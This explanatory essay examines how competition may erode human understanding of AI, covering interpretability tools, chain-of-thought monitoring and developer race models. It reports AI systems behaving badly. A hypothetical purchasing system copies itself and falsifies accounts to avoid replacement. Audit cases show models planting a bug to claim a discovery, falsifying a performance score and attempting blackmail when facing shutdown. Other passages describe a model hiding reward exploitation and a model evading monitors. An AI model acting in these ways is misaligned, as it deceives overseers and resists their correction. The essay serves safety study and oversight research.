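# Failure to understand AI systems under competitive pressure: explicit misalignment or gradual human irrelevance

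## Two ways a failure to understand AI could end

Modern AI systems, including the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that developers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Developers can test what a network does, but they can explain only a small part of how it does it. Companies compete to build these systems, other organisations compete to use them, and both have reasons to go ahead before anyone can explain how the systems work. Researchers have described two bad outcomes this could lead to. In one, AI systems act on goals that nobody intended and come into open conflict with people. In the other, people lose their say over the economy, culture and government without any AI system turning against them, because AI has taken over the work that used to give them that say.

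### A trained system has no author

A programmer who wants a payroll program to deduct tax at a certain rate writes a line of code that does so. If the deduction comes out wrong, another programmer can find that line. Large programs are too much for any one person to understand in full, but somebody had a reason for writing each piece.

A neural network consists of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each simple unit in the network affects the others. Training starts from weights that give useless outputs. A training program feeds in examples, scores the outputs, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this a very large number of times. For a language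 model, the score at first measures how well the network predicts the next piece of a text; later rounds of training score whole answers or finished tasks. The result is a set of weights that scored well, but no one wrote down why a given input should lead to a given output. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviours, and that they end up with billions of adjusted weights in a web that "no human can easily decipher".

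A good test score is evidence of how a network behaves on the examples its developers tried, but much weaker evidence of why it behaves that way. Two networks can get the same score for different reasons and then behave differently in a situation the tests never covered.

Researchers can sometimes work out the reasons afterwards. The OpenAI team trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections, and then searched for the smallest part of a model that could still do a simple task. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The team found a handful of components that detect a quotation mark, classify it as single or double, find the opening mark from the end of the text and copy its type. These components still did the task when the team removed the rest of the model,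 and the model failed when the team deleted their few connections. This explanation is about as complete as they get, but the task is tiny, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and OpenAI concedes that large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

This kind of research is called interpretability. It explains an AI system's behaviour by examining its internal computations. OpenAI uses the word more loosely, to include reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It is better to distinguish the two, because a chain of thought is itself an output of the model. It is often informative, but a reader who relies on it is trusting that it matches the underlying computation.

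### Knowing the mechanism and judging the work

In another sense, a person can understand an AI system without examining its internals, if they can judge the quality of its work and its effects on the world. This requires knowledge of the field in which the system is used, such as medicine or logistics, which a specialist in neural networks may not have.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about how AI systems might come to disempower humanity, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano admits that if someone showed him an Amazon warehouse, he could not say what was going on in it. He trusts that there are reasons for what happens there. He does not think this is bad in itself, since most people will never understand most things. But he expects that in more and more important domains, no human will be left who knows what is going on.

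Suppose a company that makes kitchen appliances hands its purchasing to an AI system, which forecasts how many motors, cables and cartons the factory will need, collects quotes, negotiates, signs contracts and pays the bills. In the first year, the company still employs its old buyers, who know the price of copper and which supplier delivers late. They review each month's orders and find them sensible, and cheaper than their own would have been. But they don't know how the system makes its decisions. When it drops a supplier the firm has used for twenty years, it may have foreseen a bankruptcy, it may have picked up a bias against suppliers with short names from its training data, or it may be avoiding the supplier whose invoices the auditors read most closely. The buyers can't tell which from the orders, because all three would lead to the same ones.

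In the opposite case, interpretability has advanced so far after ten years that a specialist can trace every order through the network and confirm that the system's only aim is to get the firm what it needs at the lowest total cost. But the firm's human buyers have left. The system has negotiated contracts with the suppliers' AI systems that run to thousands of pages, with prices that depend on rebates and options no employee has learned to value. Although the specialist can state exactly what the system is computing, nobody in the firm can say whether it was wise to depend on a single motor factory for the next eight years.

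People can therefore have either kind of understanding without the other, but the two affect each other. Christiano points out that the less people understand a domain, or the less time they have to look into it, the more they will train AI systems on outcomes alone, doing what the AI proposes and rewarding it if the result looks good. He compares this to selecting an organism for its fitness rather than for how it makes decisions. While the appliance firm still employs buyers, they can correct the system's reasoning as well as its results, for example by telling it that a cheap quote from an unknown workshop needs a second look. Once the buyers have gone, the firm can reward little except a lower bill. A firm that can no longer judge the work therefore also loses some of its influence over what kind of mechanism the training produces.

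### The purchasing system down each path

Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its developer or user wants. It doesn't depend on how skilled the system is. An intent-aligned purchasing system may still order too many cartons after a bad forecast, and a system can forecast perfectly while pursuing the wrong aim.

Explicit misalignment is the failure in which AI systems act on goals nobody intended and seriously conflict with human interests. Suppose the appliance firm's system was trained to increase the savings shown in the accounts, and the resulting network aims, in effect, to keep its score high and stop anyone from lowering it. For years this aim leads to excellent purchasing, which earns the system high scores and wider authority. (Christiano's argument about influence-seeking, behaviour that gains or keeps power whatever final goal it serves, starts from this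 coincidence.) The buyers check the orders and find nothing wrong, because the orders are still good. Then the directors decide to replace the system. It uses its signing authority and budget to pay a shell company that rents computers on which a copy of it can run, and it hides the payments with false entries in the accounts. Even buyers who could judge every order would have had no warning. Only someone who could read the network's mechanism, or who had tested the system in a situation where behaving badly served its real aim better than behaving well, would have had much chance of catching it.

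The police could deal with one such firm, but the catastrophe Christiano has in mind requires many such systems, widely deployed in factories, data centres, law enforcement and armies before anything goes badly wrong.

Gradual disempowerment, a term Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced in a paper in early 2025, is the failure in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them. This doesn't require an AI revolt. In this version of the story, the purchasing system has no hidden goal and does what the firm asks, but the firm is under pressure from competitors. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates that pressure with an imaginary Hammer Co., whose head likes the staff and has known their families for years. A competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so Hammer Co. must do the same or close.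 The appliance firm lets its buyers go for the same reason, and the managers who understood the buyers' work retire. Eventually, the parts the purchasing system selects determine what the factory can build, and the designers fit their designs to them.

The directors still meet and vote. One year they want to go back to buying from local suppliers. The only estimate of the cost comes from the purchasing system, and no employee can check it. The system predicts that the firm would lose its market to rivals that don't buy locally, so the directors vote the idea down. The system has not deceived them or disobeyed an order, but they can no longer take the firm anywhere that competition was not already taking it. Gradual disempowerment is this loss of control across a whole society, and "human irrelevance" is its end state.

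How bad that would be depends on whether the disempowerment is relative, meaning people lose their share of influence but still live well, or absolute, meaning they lose even the ability to secure basic needs. The directors and former buyers might hold shares in a booming company and live comfortably for life. Or the shares might keep their value only as long as institutions enforced ownership, and by then those institutions would also run on AI.

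Official definitions of "loss of control" fit explicit misalignment better than gradual disempowerment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The appliance firm loses this ability on the path of explicit misalignment. On the path of gradual disempowerment, an employee could still switch the purchasing system off at any time, but the firm could no longer operate without it.

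The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, comes closer by dividing loss of control into "active" and "passive" scenarios. In active scenarios, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive ones, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems and stop checking them. Passive loss of control is still narrower than gradual disempowerment. It concerns only the oversight of decisions and leaves out the leverage that workers and citizens have now because others need their work. Bengio and colleagues also observed that researchers had given the most attention to active scenarios that no developer intends. This bias persists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, mentions competitive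 pressure as a cause of passive loss but covers only the active, unintended kind.

### Where the contrast comes from

The contrast between a sudden and a gradual end predates today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the disasters that could end humanity's prospects into four classes, including "bangs" and "whimpers". Bangs are sudden extinctions, and one of his examples was a badly programmed superintelligence. In a whimper, a civilisation far more advanced than ours drifts gradually and irrevocably away from everything people value. His main example was competition among digital minds, in which those that copy themselves quickly and spend nothing on what he called hobbies would outgrow the rest. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* used both words for scenarios much closer to ordinary business. His whimper is a world that gets ever better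 at pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want, until human reasoning no longer steers it. His bang is a sudden breakdown after influence-seeking systems have spread. Vox summarised the whimper as "human irrelevance". Replying to readers, Christiano said Vox's account of the whimper was more accurate than its account of the bang.

Christiano's two stories do not match these two endings exactly. Both describe what happens if nobody solves intent alignment, whereas the purchasing system that empties out the appliance firm is aligned in that sense. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, described the later idea, in which the systems are aligned, to CBS News as AI taking over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, instead divides the risks by speed, into "decisive"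 catastrophes and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller social harms build up past a threshold. An accumulative catastrophe could involve misaligned systems or perfectly obedient ones.

### From competition to failure

The worry is that competition leaves people with less understanding of the AI systems they build and use, and that this leads to explicit misalignment or gradual disempowerment. Either of these steps might not happen. Developers in a race may neglect interpretability, but they may also invest in it because customers will pay for predictable systems. Customers may stop checking the AI's work, or an expensive mistake may persuade them to keep a few good human buyers on staff.

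Failure to understand AI seems more necessary for explicit misalignment than for gradual disempowerment. A hidden goal survives only as long as nobody can see it, so explicit misalignment on any large scale nearly requires that people not understand the mechanism. In the gradual case, the head of Hammer Co. understands what the robots are for and what will happen to the staff, and buys them anyway. Competition causes the harm directly there, and better understanding would help only if it gave people a way to act on it together. Explicit misalignment, however, may not require competition among customers. Christiano thought in 2019 that if AI progressed fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside a single laboratory, before the systems had spread through the economy.

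He was also far from certain that any of it would happen. Failure was not his median expectation in 2019, and in the talk he conceded that the whole argument for takeover might prove to be "crazy talk". He added that if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably arrive in advance. This is a reasonable hope for hidden goals, because a developer can test a system and watch what it does. Nobody can run such a test on a society in which people slowly stop mattering, so the evidence there has to come from records of who still does the work and makes the decisions.

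## How far AI systems can be understood today

Developers investigate why a language model behaves as it does mainly by examining the numbers inside the network while it runs and the model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought. In 2026, researchers got better at interpreting the numbers, while the chain of thought of at least one leading model became less informative.

### Why one neuron carries several concepts

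A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and each of the network's many layers reads that list and adds to its values. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine what the model writes next. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. A developer can print out every activation, but it is hard to say what they mean.

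One simple way to study a network is to see what makes a single neuron, or unit, respond. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, although researchers have found some in image networks that seemed to respond to something specific, such as whiskers. The usual explanation for the mixed responses, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity across many neurons.

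A toy network with two neurons can hold three concepts this way. Suppose the pattern for "tax" is (1, 0), for "horse" (−0.5, 0.87) and for "Paris" (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows at equal angles. If a text is only about horses, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). Multiplying them by the matching numbers in each pattern and adding the results gives about 1 for "horse" and −0.5 for the other two, which identifies the concept present. But the first neuron takes part in all three patterns, so nobody could label it by looking at it alone. The scheme also works only when few concepts are active at once. If all three are present at full strength, the patterns cancel to (0, 0), and the activations no longer show which concepts are present. Most texts involve only a small part of what a model has learned, so a large network can usually tolerate the overlap.

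### Separating the concepts and tracing their effects

In a real network, nobody knows the patterns in advance. To find them, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts a list of activations h into a much longer list of strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a pattern that the autoencoder has learned. In its common form, the training minimises

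‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the use of many patterns at once, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The learned patterns, called features, come without labels, so a person or another AI system has to look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and guess what it stands for.

A guess about what a neuron represents, based on the text that most activates it, can be wrong. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how researchers studying BERT, an older language model, found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron. The pattern disappeared when they tried a different collection of texts.

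Features show which concepts are present but not how the model gets from one to the next. To study those steps, researchers take a single prompt and calculate how much a small change in each feature would change the later features and the output. They draw the results as a graph, and its strongest paths suggest a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. The hypothesis may hold only for that prompt, and finding one can take a lot of work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months locating the components that a model called Chinchilla used for one task, and those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the question's format.

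A network may also represent something without using it. A classifier that detects a concept in the activations shows only that the information is there. To test whether the network uses it, researchers remove, strengthen or replace the feature while the network is running and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

### Words a model is ready to say

Such interventions are the main evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers wanted to find the concepts a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to.

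Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a question about cause and effect: if the activations at layer ℓ change slightly, how do the activations at the last layer change, for this token and for later ones? A table of rates of change, called a Jacobian matrix, gives the answer for one prompt. The team averaged these tables over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all token positions t′ ≥ t.

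The averaging removes the peculiarities of individual prompts and leaves what an activation tends to make the model say. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's last step produces a ranked list of words.

One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the other activations unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

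The experiments also showed the method's limits. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown the word "Spanish" in both tasks, so the team could not tell from a readout alone whether the model was relying on it. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the model uses these verbalizable concepts for deliberate, multi-step reasoning but does not need them for practised skills such as continuing a text. Deleting the strongest concepts across a wide range of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judging the sentiment of a text. The concepts also account for less than a tenth of the variation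 in the activations, and the team leaves most of the rest unexplained.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which is some evidence that the lens works on models other than Claude.

### Looking inside during an audit

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Most of these tests measure behaviour, which often has several possible explanations. In one audit of Opus 4.5, the auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the model left them out of its answer. It might have been protecting its developer's reputation, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests the model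 had classed them as a trick.

Gurnee and colleagues also found more worrying cases in transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had failed to find a bug in some code, so it planted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file that stored the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. A careful reader might have caught both from the actions alone, but the lens adds evidence that they were not innocent mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens influenced the decision to release the model.

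The most useful audit experiment used a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, so the team deleted the patterns for about thirty such words and ran the test again. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). It still declined in the large majority, often on ethical grounds. Deleting patterns may disturb a model in other ways, so 7% is a poor estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real office. The result does show that the absence of blackmail in the first test depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

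The team also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its scoring system and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the question was 17 times 23, but never in those of a comparison model. This is encouraging, but the team knew which words to look for. Someone auditing a new model without knowing its hidden aim would have to notice such words among the twenty-five highest-ranked words at many positions and layers.

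Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. It reads only concepts with one-token names, and it lists words without the relations between them, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some readouts make no sense to anyone. A bad habit that training had reinforced often enough might also bypass the concepts the lens can read, as fluent Spanish does.

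### The reasoning a model writes out

People can read a chain of thought without these tools. It is informative because a network can do only so much calculation before it produces the next token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Gurnee's team saw this directly when deleting the verbalizable concepts hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less if the model wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. On hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning therefore has to pass through text that people can read, and developers use other AI models to monitor that text at scale.

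The same explanation implies that whatever the network can work out within its layers need not appear in the text. When training scores only the final answer, it does not directly reward an accurate account of how the model reached it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

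In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to tell from Astra's visible reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. To measure this, OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer, and checked the monitor's replies against the known facts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether they saw only the chain of thought or everything. They did better on Astra when they saw only its actions.

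Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. But it persisted in one set of health questions, where a change introduced by the testers shifted Astra's answers. In its written reasoning, Astra justified those answers on grounds that seemed independent of the change and didn't mention the change's influence.

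Two other measurements help explain why. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, gave Astra competition mathematics problems without letting it write any reasoning. It estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while for Sol the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also tested how well its models follow instructions about the form of their own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about a thousand tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When given a history question and told to think about something else, Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

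The written reasoning of a model that can do this is weaker evidence than that of a model that can't, though the model is not necessarily hiding anything. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors, but it could not conceal long calculations that it needed to write out.

OpenAI doesn't know why control over the written reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it did not directly score the chain of thought in any significant way during training, and quite confident that a change of architecture is not responsible. It decided to release Astra because the model behaved better than Sol in its alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is evidence of better behaviour, but if a model writes down less of its reasoning, some reduction in flags would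 be expected even if its behaviour had not improved. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations as a possible alternative to reading the chain of thought.

### How much explanation is possible

AI Frontiers argues that explaining networks component by component will fail because they are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. Meteorologists, similarly, don't predict the weather by following each molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and the article argues that people probably can't compress its behaviour into a paragraph they could hold in mind. If a short explanation were enough, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

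The article cites a decade of disappointing results as evidence for this. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In March 2025, DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The article calls the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommends studying patterns across many neurons without first working out how the individual parts function. Its author has used that approach in research, and so is not a neutral judge of it.

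The compression argument is convincing against explaining a whole model but less convincing against answering narrower questions. An auditor doesn't need to explain everything a model can do to find out whether it took a scenario for a test, and Gurnee's team answered that question well enough to change the test's result. Their lens also reads patterns across many neurons and leaves most of the network unexplained. Its success is evidence that looking inside a model can be useful, but it provides little evidence that complete explanations are coming.

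Some interpretability researchers expect their work to add useful evidence but never to make anyone highly confident that a model is safe. Finding a deceptive mechanism can show that something is wrong, but failing to find one shows little, because no one has an independent record of everything the network computes to check how much the search missed. A sufficiently capable system might also learn to arrange its activations so that the usual tools give misleading results. These researchers therefore see internal checks as one of several imperfect safeguards, alongside behavioural tests and chain-of-thought monitoring.

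How much an additional check helps depends on whether it misses the same cases as the existing ones. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses one bad action in ten and an internal check misses half. If their failures are unrelated, only one bad action in twenty gets past both, but if the internal check misses everything the monitor misses, it adds nothing. The Jacobian lens should do well on multi-step reasoning that Astra doesn't write down, which the monitor misses. Neither is likely to catch a well-practised habit that requires no deliberation.

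Optimists expect the tools to keep improving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The Jacobian lens, at least, takes little enough computation for wide use, since reading a layer requires a single matrix multiplication once someone has computed the table. AI systems could also do much of the labour, such as inspecting every feature in a dictionary too long for people to read, but people would then have to decide how far to trust the results.

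In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in the journal *Science* that AI is advancing faster than people's grasp of how it works. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their concern that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that these systems increasingly understand people, including their fears and need to belong, while people understand AI less and less. Tools like the Jacobian lens show things about models that nobody could see a few years ago, so the claim that people understand AI less and less is hard to accept literally. It is more plausible as a claim that the gap between what the systems can do and what anyone can explain is widening.

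Their other two concerns are developments that would make AI systems even harder to understand. If AI systems take over the design of training, people may no longer be able to explain even the rules that shape a model. And a system that can predict what will convince a human reader, and can control what it writes in its chain of thought, could produce reasoning that satisfies the reader whether or not it is accurate.

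## How competition between developers affects interpretability work

How much work developers put into explaining their models partly determines whether the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can explain keeps widening. Competition can both discourage and encourage this work. Studying a model before release takes time and staff that a rival may be using to build a better model. But a developer that understands its model may be able to fix it faster, or sell it to customers who would otherwise refuse it.

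### A game with two developers

Two developers can both want to understand their models better and still end up understanding them less. In the following example, North and South are about to release competing models. Each can study its model first or skip the study and release early. The payoffs are illustrative numbers that combine profit and safety, and North's is listed first.

| | South studies | South skips |
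|---|---|---|
| **North studies** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **North skips** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

If South studies, North gets 9 by skipping and 6 by studying. If South skips, North gets 4 by skipping and 2 by studying. North does better by skipping either way, and so does South, so both skip and get 4 each when they could have had 6 each. Exchanging promises doesn't help much, because a developer that believes its rival's promise gains 3 by breaking its own.

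Now suppose that studying a model brings a private benefit b, such as fewer faults to repair after release. If its rival studies, a developer does better by studying when 6 + b is more than 9. If its rival skips, it does better by studying when 2 + b is more than 4. Both developers therefore study if b is above 3, and neither does if b is below 2. Between 2 and 3, each does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one studies and one skips. At b = 2.5, the one that studies gets 4.5 and the one that skips gets 9, so each would rather its rival did the studying. A fine for skipping has the same thresholds, so a regulator that could reliably impose one above 3 would get both to study.

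Much of the disagreement about competition and interpretability comes down to how large b is in practice, and whether anyone could enforce the fine.

### More teams, and how much they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models races with more competitors, who may not know one another's strength. In these races, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

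Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, skimping rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. They first considered teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s·e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning without the cut, and in the cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when s·e/μ = 1/n,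 so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en.

Teams that know only their own capability x choose a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams take fewer safety precautions to compensate.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's choice of safety level s depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up and the enmity e between teams. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. It compares s − Δ, the most it could expect from winning, with s(1 − e), its expected payoff if it lets the leader win. It gives up only if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without being overtaken. With a margin of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

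Putting some values into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Learning that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team another reason to take risks. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, as in the last row, it is safer for all the teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

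Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak. Lower enmity always helps, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

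Leading AI developers are closer to full information about one another than to ignorance, since they publish test scores for their models and can try one another's products. They are also close in capability. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In the model, a close race among well-informed and hostile teams is about the most dangerous case.

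In the model, however, every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a discussion page on the AI risk forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Interpretability could be one of these, because a tool that finds a dangerous goal may also find an ordinary bug. The model also has only one race with one winner, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from what went wrong.

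### Release dates come sooner than explanations

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google DeepMind's researchers once needed months to find the components that a much older model used for a single task. If every explanation took that long, most models would be obsolete before anyone explained them.

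Some interpretability work carries over from one model to the next. Researchers can apply an existing method, such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens, to a new model in much less time than it took to invent the method. The release schedule does more harm to slow work, such as finding out why a new model behaves strangely or whether last year's tool still gives accurate readings.

For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making its successors more capable. The wait gives human researchers time to examine the new model's properties, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. He has said Anthropic's own wait may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines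 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap between 14 days and what he proposes for everyone is some evidence that competition shortens the time developers set aside for examining new models, although Anthropic also describes the shorter wait as an experiment.

Schedules could get tighter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November that AI-driven research could produce a burst of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to speed up work on monitoring, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he thinks that work is unlikely to keep pace.

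### The same people could be improving the model

Interpretability draws on many of the same skills as making models more capable. In the months before December 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models. Constantin reported that it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. These people could evidently do either kind of work, and until the autumn Anthropic had them working on capabilities.

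The reports list alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards as the areas receiving resources, but give no figure for interpretability. There seem to be no public figures for any leading developer's interpretability spending or staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says only that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether interpretability's share has risen or fallen as competition has intensified. Even a growing interpretability team could be falling behind if the models it has to explain grow faster.

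Competition for chips probably limits how thoroughly a developer can examine its largest models more than it limits basic research. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei estimated in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Finding and labelling the rest would take computing power that could otherwise train a new model or serve customers. Amodei also pointed out that academics can study many parts of the problem without huge computing resources.

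### The price of readable reasoning

A language model may perform worse if it has to reason in text. When it reasons step by step, only the token it has just written carries information from its last layer back to its first. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), whereas the last layer's activations consist of thousands of numbers. Researchers have experimented with designs that feed those activations straight back into the network, which can pass on far more information at each step but leaves no written reasoning for a person or a monitor to read.

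A developer that rules out these designs risks falling behind a rival that adopts one. How large the advantage would be in a leading commercial model is unclear, and OpenAI does not attribute Astra's less informative reasoning to a design of this kind. Ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make reasoning harder to monitor. A short chain of thought costs less to produce and gives the customer an answer sooner, so a developer can want one without intending to hide what the model is doing.

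OpenAI now treats the loss of readable reasoning as a problem for the whole industry. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They said the test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They argued that shared standards would protect cautious developers from a competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). That argument makes sense only if a developer expects to fall behind when it preserves monitorability and its competitors do not.

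### Rivals can use the results

Once a developer publishes an interpretability method, its competitors can use it without having paid for the research. Suppose a method costs $5 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of four companies. It is worth $12 million in total, but no company gains by paying for it alone. The problem is larger for safety, because if better understanding prevents an accident that would have hurt the whole public, the developer responsible gets only a small part of the benefit.

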